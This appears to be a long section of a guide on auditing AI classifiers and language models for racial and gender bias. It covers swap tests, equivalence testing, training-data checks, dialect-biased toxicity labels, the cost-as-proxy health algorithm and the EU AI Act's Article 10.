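| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates are close to the planted values, but the analysis can't distinguish the two smallest disparities from zero. The largest ranking penalty Lukk reported was 0.067 positions, equivalent to losing one place in one of every 15 rankings. The planted disparities therefore show that the audit would have detected a large bias in triage, but they don't show that it would have detected one of the size in dispute.

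An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a margin the auditor fixed in advance, in either direction. It consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, and both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. For hiring, the estimated difference in rank between Black and White names was 0.008 positions, with a standard error of 0.027. The 90% interval runs from −0.036 to 0.052, inside the margin of ±0.067, so the data exclude a penalty of the published size. With the original 150 sets, the equivalence bound was 0.174, and Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 more sets after seeing that result.

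They did not extend the rankings in lending and triage. The smallest differences those rankings could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty of 0.067 could exist in either field. In all three fields, the ratings data exclude the published advantage of 0.090 points for Black names, but only narrowly in hiring, where the bound was 0.084. Black names were rated an estimated 0.047 points higher in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending, so a small preference for them in ratings is quite possible.

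Young and Matthews also found a mixture of tight and loose bounds on group differences when they varied patients' race and sex in descriptions of acute pain. None of 1,386 comparisons across 24 model configurations was significant after correction, and the models' pain ratings differed between groups by less than one point on a scale of 0 to 10. In their first study, however, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids. Reporting only the lack of significant results would make the two findings look equally strong.

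### Why other audits found disparities

| Audit | Group signal | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 14 models | Names | Yes or no, one applicant at a time | GPT-3.5 favours White names by 2.1 points; nine newer models favour Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points; four show no significant gap |
| Karvonen and Marks, models from 2024 and 2025 | Names and pronouns, or colleges | Yes or no, with details of a real company | Gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female applicants |
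| Keita and colleagues, 5 mostly older models | Names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words | Salary estimate | Men's versions 1.0% to 2.8% higher |
| Lukk, 14 models | Names | Rating, ranking or dividing $10,000 | Direction depends on the format |
| Vohra and Ravikiran, 5 models from 2025 and 2026 | Names | Rating, yes or no, or ranking | No significant gap |

The choice of models explains some of the disagreement, since GPT-3.5 favours White names and newer models don't. But Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5, which Vohra and Ravikiran also tested, favoured Black names by 1.04 points. This doesn't contradict the null result, because an advantage of that size in one model moves the average of five by only 0.2 points, which is within the confidence interval for hiring decisions.

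The test's format can change the result even for a single model. Lukk cites an audit in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 preferred women's names when choosing among candidates but gave women lower salaries when assessing them individually. In Lukk's own experiment, the models mostly divided the money equally when the requests differed only in the name. When the requests also differed in other ways, the average racial disparity rose from $36 to $121. Context can also affect the result. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates could produce bias, as the company details did.

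The choice of group signal may be the largest source of disagreement. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race by a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals produced significant racial gaps in opposite directions. An auditor using only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of the gap 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

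Names were a weak signal of race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it inferred "Black" from Black-sounding names in only 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list of names, and Llama 3.1 did so in 5% to 11%. A null result with names may therefore mean only that the model didn't infer race from them. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that they did not check for this.

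A stronger signal may change more than the apparent group. In one résumé pair from Keita and colleagues, Mrs. Emily Walker is a "people manager" and Mr. Ryan Allen is a "technical lead". A recruiter could have a legitimate reason to pay a technical lead more. In the model and role combinations where the names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect on salary, they accounted for only a third to three fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest.

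Most of these audits tested chat models, not classifiers built on embeddings. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 audit of embeddings, in which résumé searches favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons. The null results for current chat models therefore provide little evidence about search or classification systems that compare embeddings.

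### Guessing the group from the output

If a system writes text, comparing its outputs pair by pair is hard because any two replies will differ somewhat. An auditor can instead train a classifier to guess the user's group from the reply. If the classifier does better than chance on new replies, the system treats the groups differently in some way.

In *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, Wang, Clark and Peña (2026) applied this design to three open models acting as librarians. Each model answered 2,500 emails to academic libraries and 2,500 to public ones, signed with names that signalled sex and one of six racial or ethnic groups. Three kinds of classifier then predicted the sender's group from how often a reply used each of the 50 most frequent content words. None predicted race significantly better than chance for any model. The only significant results for sex came from Llama 3.1 in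 academic libraries, where the best classifier was right 55.8% of the time. The main clue was the word "Dear", which began 66.1% of the model's replies to women and 48.4% of its replies to men.

Those two percentages also show that a trained classifier can miss a difference between the groups. Guessing "woman" whenever a reply begins with "Dear", and "man" otherwise, would be right for 66.1% of the women and 51.6% of the men, or 58.9% on average, which is better than all three trained classifiers. A classifier's failure to guess the group is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment, just as a probe's failure is weak evidence that an embedding contains no group information.

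Word counts are also a poor measure of a reply's quality. Wang and colleagues point out that two sets of replies could use the same words equally often and still differ in accuracy or in the usefulness of the sources they recommend. The auditor also has to keep the classifier from relying on words in the reply that directly identify the group. Wang and colleagues removed "Mr." and "Ms." for this reason, although doing so can also hide a difference in how a system addresses people.

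### What a swap test leaves out

Besides race and gender, names also suggest education, income and citizenship, according to research cited by Keita and colleagues. A penalty for a name may therefore be a penalty for apparent class or foreign origin. The distinction matters to a developer looking for the cause, though little to the rejected applicant. Using names from different social classes within each group can help separate these effects.

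Swapping can also damage the text. Changing only the pronoun in "John went to his house" gives "John went to her house", which seems to be about two people, so Zhao and colleagues first replaced names with placeholders. Dialect is even harder to isolate, because rewriting a request in African American English also changes its grammar and reading level. OLMo 2, one of three models Tonneau and colleagues tested, never inferred that the writers of such requests were Black, yet it had the largest dialect disparities. It may have responded to the wording without associating it with a group.

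The most important limit of a swap test is that it doesn't change proxies for the group. Suppose a screening classifier ignores names, rejects everyone who has been out of work for more than a year, and accepts everyone else. Among qualified applicants, 30% of the women and 10% of the men have been out of work that long. Swapping the names never changes a decision, so the classifier passes the test, but its true positive rate is 70% for women and 90% for men.

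A swap test is still needed when the gap between groups is small, because different effects can cancel out. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,884 résumés in which education, experience, names and addresses varied with gender and race roughly as they do in the US population. They then estimated how much of each gap in a model's scores came from qualifications, from names and addresses, and from a direct effect of group membership. In 6 of 120 evaluations, the direct effect nearly cancelled the combined effect of the other factors, leaving almost no overall gap.

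## Examining training data for bias

A test of a classifier's decisions can reveal a disparity without showing where the classifier learned it. The source may be the task data, which debiasing the representation does not change. A developer can check who is in the data, which labels and features correlate with group membership, and whether the labels are correct.

### Who is in the data

The developer should count the examples for every combination of group and label, because totals can hide gaps. For example, a dataset might contain 210 biographies of women and 190 of men, which looks balanced. But if the women are 180 nurses and 30 surgeons, and the men are 20 nurses and 170 surgeons, a classifier has only 20 biographies of male nurses to learn from. If one in ten of those men is an immigrant, only two of the biographies describe immigrant male nurses.

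The way examples are collected can also bias a dataset. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used set of 24,783 tweets. The dataset's creators started by searching for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, and crowd workers labelled 77% of the resulting tweets offensive. The share among ordinary tweets is surely much lower. Such a search also over-represents any group whose members use the listed words harmlessly among friends.

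### What goes together, and what rebalancing changes

In the invented data, women are 90% of the nurses and 15% of the surgeons, so gender strongly predicts occupation. When the labels describe texts rather than people, the developer can count how often group terms appear under each label, as Dixon and colleagues did for the word "gay" in toxic comments.

To find proxies, the developer removes names, pronouns and other explicit markers, trains a classifier to predict gender from what remains, and looks at the features with the largest weights. The sample should have equal numbers of men and women under each label, so that the result shows conditional leakage.

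A proxy affects the task classifier only if it also helps predict the label. Suppose some of the invented biographies mention a women's professional association and some mention part-time work. The developer then rebalances the data by randomly discarding biographies until each occupation has as many men as women.

| | Female nurses | Male nurses | Female surgeons | Male surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
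| Original biographies | 180 | 20 | 30 | 170 |
| Mention a women's association | 54 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Mention part-time work | 90 | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Rebalanced biographies | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Mention a women's association | 6 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Mention part-time work | 10 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Before rebalancing, 27% of nurses and 4.5% of surgeons mention a women's association, so a classifier would learn to treat such a mention as evidence that someone is a nurse. After rebalancing, the share is 15% in each occupation, so the mention no longer helps predict occupation, although it still identifies the person as a woman with certainty.

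Mentions of part-time work still help predict occupation after rebalancing. They appear for 40% of nurses and 15% of surgeons, compared with 48% and 11.5% before. Within each occupation, women also mention part-time work more often than men. If a classifier has only this feature, its most accurate rule is to label people who mention part-time work as nurses and everyone else as surgeons. This rule correctly identifies 90% of male surgeons and 80% of female surgeons. The original data lead to the same rule and the same gap. Steed and colleagues' rebalancing of Bias in Bios may have failed in the same way.

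Rebalancing also discarded three quarters of the data, and there are still only 20 male nurses.

### Balanced images, gendered models

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied the same problem in photographs. They used COCO, where the task is to list the objects in a picture, and imSitu, where the task is to name the activity. They measured the problem by how well a second classifier, which they called an attacker, could guess the gender of the person in the picture.

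- Dataset leakage is the attacker's accuracy when it receives only the correct labels. In the original biographies, guessing "woman" for nurses and "man" for surgeons is right about 88% of the time. After rebalancing it is right 50% of the time, which is chance.
- Model leakage is the attacker's accuracy when it receives the trained model's outputs instead. In the rebalanced biographies, the part-time rule labels 32% of women and 18% of men as nurses. Guessing "woman" for predicted nurses and "man" for predicted surgeons is then right for 32% of women and 82% of men, or 57% on average.

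In this example, gender can be predicted from the model's outputs but not from the correct labels. To account for the model's errors when comparing the two kinds of leakage, Wang and colleagues randomly flip correct labels until the labels are as inaccurate as the model, then measure dataset leakage again. Bias amplification is model leakage minus the adjusted dataset leakage.

They then discarded images until each object or activity appeared with roughly as many men as women. Leakage figures in the table are percentages, and chance is 50%.

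| Training images | Men | Women | Dataset leakage | Adjusted dataset leakage | Model leakage | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 16,225 | 6,601 | 67.7 | 60.5 | 70.5 | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 3,078 | 3,078 | 53.2 | 52.9 | 63.2 | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 14,199 | 10,102 | 68.3 | 56.5 | 76.9 | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 7,342 | 7,342 | 54.0 | 53.2 | 74.8 | 21.6 |

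Balancing removed most of the gender information from the labels, but the models' outputs still revealed gender 63% and 75% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled features. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, a model can use children as a clue to cooking. Since children appear with women more often than with men, the model will predict cooking too often for women, even if the training data contains as many men as women cooking.

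The amplification figures probably overstate how gendered the models' decisions were. The attackers predicted gender from a yes-or-no label for each category in the dataset but from a numerical score for each category from the model, and scores can reveal gender through differences that don't change any decision. Balancing did reduce model leakage on COCO by seven points, but it left only 27% of the images, and the model's F1 fell from 53.8 to 42.9.

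Proxies for gender remained in the images even after Wang and colleagues blacked out a box around every person. Model leakage was still 64.0% on COCO and 63.1% on imSitu, although the shape of the box may itself have been a clue. Adversarially removing gender from the model's last convolutional layer worked better, cutting amplification on COCO from 9.9 to 4.6 points while lowering F1 by 1.2 points. Combining it with balanced data cut amplification to 2.5 points, the lowest figure for that dataset, but lowered F1 to 39.0.

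### Labels that depend on dialect

Counts and associations do not show whether the labels are right. Sap and colleagues investigated this for African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, in the set of 24,783 tweets and another of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model trained on census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller set and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one.

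They trained a classifier on each set. Among tweets that the annotators had not called offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller set called 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), so an auditor who compared only accuracy would have concluded that it favoured African American English. The false positive rate may even be too low, because it is calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. If they called a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the rate does not include that error.

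The pattern also held outside the training data. Among tweets by people who had reported their own race, the same classifier labeled those by African Americans offensive about 1.5 times as often as those by white users. Using self-reported race avoids a weakness of the dialect estimate, which may depend on some of the same words as the toxicity labels. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found that classifiers trained on five sets of tweets also tended to flag African American English substantially more often.

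This evidence doesn't prove that the annotators were wrong, because the search terms could have produced the correlation, or the collected tweets could really differ in how offensive they were. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on the labelling, in which separate groups of crowd workers rated the same 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each condition. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third received a prompt to consider the author's likely race.

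| Ratings of tweets in African American English | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", could offend someone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Average, could offend someone (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average, offends the worker (0 to 1) | 0.33 | No significant change | 0.25 |

The text was the same in every condition, so the information about the author changed the ratings. Labels that change this much when one line is added are unreliable as ground truth, even though the experiment doesn't establish which ratings are correct. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

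The result also means that the advice to hide group signals when relabelling does not suit every task. Hiding them makes sense for admissions files, where the applicant's group should not affect the score. But whether a phrase is an insult can depend on who says it, so annotators may need to know the speaker's dialect.

Another check is to compare how different kinds of annotators rate the same texts. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic, and African American English as more toxic, than other annotators did. *Annotators with Attitudes* also reports that Perspective, a popular toxicity detector, rated anti-Black language more like the annotators who scored high for racist beliefs.

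Developers can run this check only if they keep the individual ratings, because majority votes hide disagreement. If a quarter of the workers speak a dialect and five random workers rate each tweet, dialect speakers will be the majority on only about one tweet in ten. Hiring experts may not remove the bias, since *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites research in which experts and crowd workers showed similar biases.

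### Health costs in place of health needs

A label can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, the source of the earlier example of spending as a proxy for need. The manufacturer had trained it to predict medical costs, without using race as an input. The researchers had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital, along with their later costs and medical records, so they could compare the label with a second measure.

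The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost but not when judged by illness. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, these were $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Measurements of blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

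The two findings are consistent because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. A perfect prediction of cost would therefore underrate Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on enrolment by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

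Doctors could also enrol patients with lower scores, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores.

### Labels written by language models

Many developers now use language models to label their data. This saves money, but a model's errors can all be in the same direction. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes research from 2025 in which two older models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, labeled too few texts as abusive across several datasets and prompts. Averaging labels from repeated runs or reworded prompts would not remove this kind of error.

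*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) is the largest recent audit of group bias in such labels. Törnberg collected more than 4 million judgements from 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One experiment put different names into 211 short biographies. The other used 35 pairs of texts, each pair giving the same content in standard American English and in African American English. The table gives the average difference in how often the models answered yes, in percentage points.

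| Question about the text or person | Black name minus white name | African American English minus standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Professional in tone? | – | −77.4 |
| Toxic? | – | +9.1 |

The evidence about names is weaker than it first appears. Only 116 of 2,964 comparisons were significant after correction for multiple tests. Törnberg stresses that 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the average difference was only 1.2 points. The models were all given the same biographies and were probably trained on overlapping text, so their results are not independent.

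The dialect differences are much larger, but they rest on few texts, which may use the dialect's features more densely than most speakers do. Some people would defend the result for professional tone as a judgement about formality, but Törnberg argues that African American English has its own consistent rules and that no linguistic fact justifies the penalty. The toxicity result is harder to defend either way, because the two versions have the same content.

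Names and dialect shifted hireability in opposite directions. An auditor who swapped only names would conclude that the models slightly favour Black applicants. One of the 19 models, GPT-5 mini, also scored the rubric in Isley and colleagues' admissions study. They checked the model for gender cues but not dialect.

The usual way to validate such labels is to compare a small sample with human labels, but Törnberg warns that this is unlikely to find the bias. Suppose a sample has 500 texts, 50 of them in African American English, and a model mislabels 14% of those and 5% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 94.1%, compared with 95% if it mislabelled 5% of all the texts, and that difference is easy to overlook. If the human annotators share the bias, the comparison won't show even that difference. A correspondence test, which gives the labelling model the same text in both dialects, would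 be more sensitive.

### Clean data and biased classifiers

A dataset can pass all these checks and still produce a biased classifier. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that models may learn to associate African American English with abuse even from perfect labels. If most of the tweets the search terms brought in from that dialect were abusive, the dialect predicts abuse within the dataset. A classifier will then flag ambiguous but harmless tweets in the dialect more readily than similar tweets in standard English.

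The checks also cover only what someone thought to count, and nobody had counted the children in the photographs. A pretrained model may add its own associations too, as in Steed and colleagues' toxicity experiment.

Conversely, a flaw in the data may have little effect on the classifier. To find out whether a suspected bias matters, the developer can retrain on altered data:

1. Change the data only in the suspected respect, for instance by replacing the label, balancing the groups or deleting a feature.
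2. Retrain with the same settings, several times, to see how much the results vary by chance.
3. If the change removes examples, also retrain on data from which the same number of examples has gone at random.
4. Compare the gaps between groups on one test set, using labels that do not share the suspected flaw.

Obermeyer and colleagues did this for the health algorithm's label by training new models on the same patients, again without race, and changing only what the models had to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% by predicted cost and 26.7% of the top 3% by predicted number of active chronic conditions, so the choice of label nearly doubled their share. The patients selected for illness accounted for a modestly smaller share of all spending, 12.1% compared with 16.5% for those selected for cost.

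The new share is still far below the 46.5% in the simulation, which used patients' actual illnesses instead of predictions. Using the number of chronic conditions as the label could also underestimate how sick people with poor access to care are, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

A retraining test in which nothing changes is harder to interpret. Balancing the photographs barely affected amplification, but the data could still have been harmful, because balancing left the unlabelled proxies in place. In the invented biographies, rebalancing leaves the gap for surgeons at 10 points, whereas deleting the mentions of part-time work closes it, so only the second test identifies the source. Deleting those mentions also removes a genuine clue to occupation, so the developer may not want to keep the change.

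### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

European law will make part of this examination compulsory. Article 10 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in employment, education and credit. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the provider of a system trained on data must, among other things:

- document design choices, the origin of the data, and steps such as labelling and cleaning;
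- state its assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure;
- examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them;
- identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them;
- use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

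These duties apply to training, validation and test data. The duty most relevant to the health algorithm is to state assumptions, because its maker would have had to write down that cost stands for need. But the article doesn't set a numerical limit on disparities or require a particular test.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of Article 10 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was the delay in writing the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance.

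The same regulation moved the rules on sensitive data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, which already applies. Checking for racial bias usually requires data on race, and European privacy law restricts the use of such data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, providers may use it to detect and correct bias only when this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would be inadequate. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
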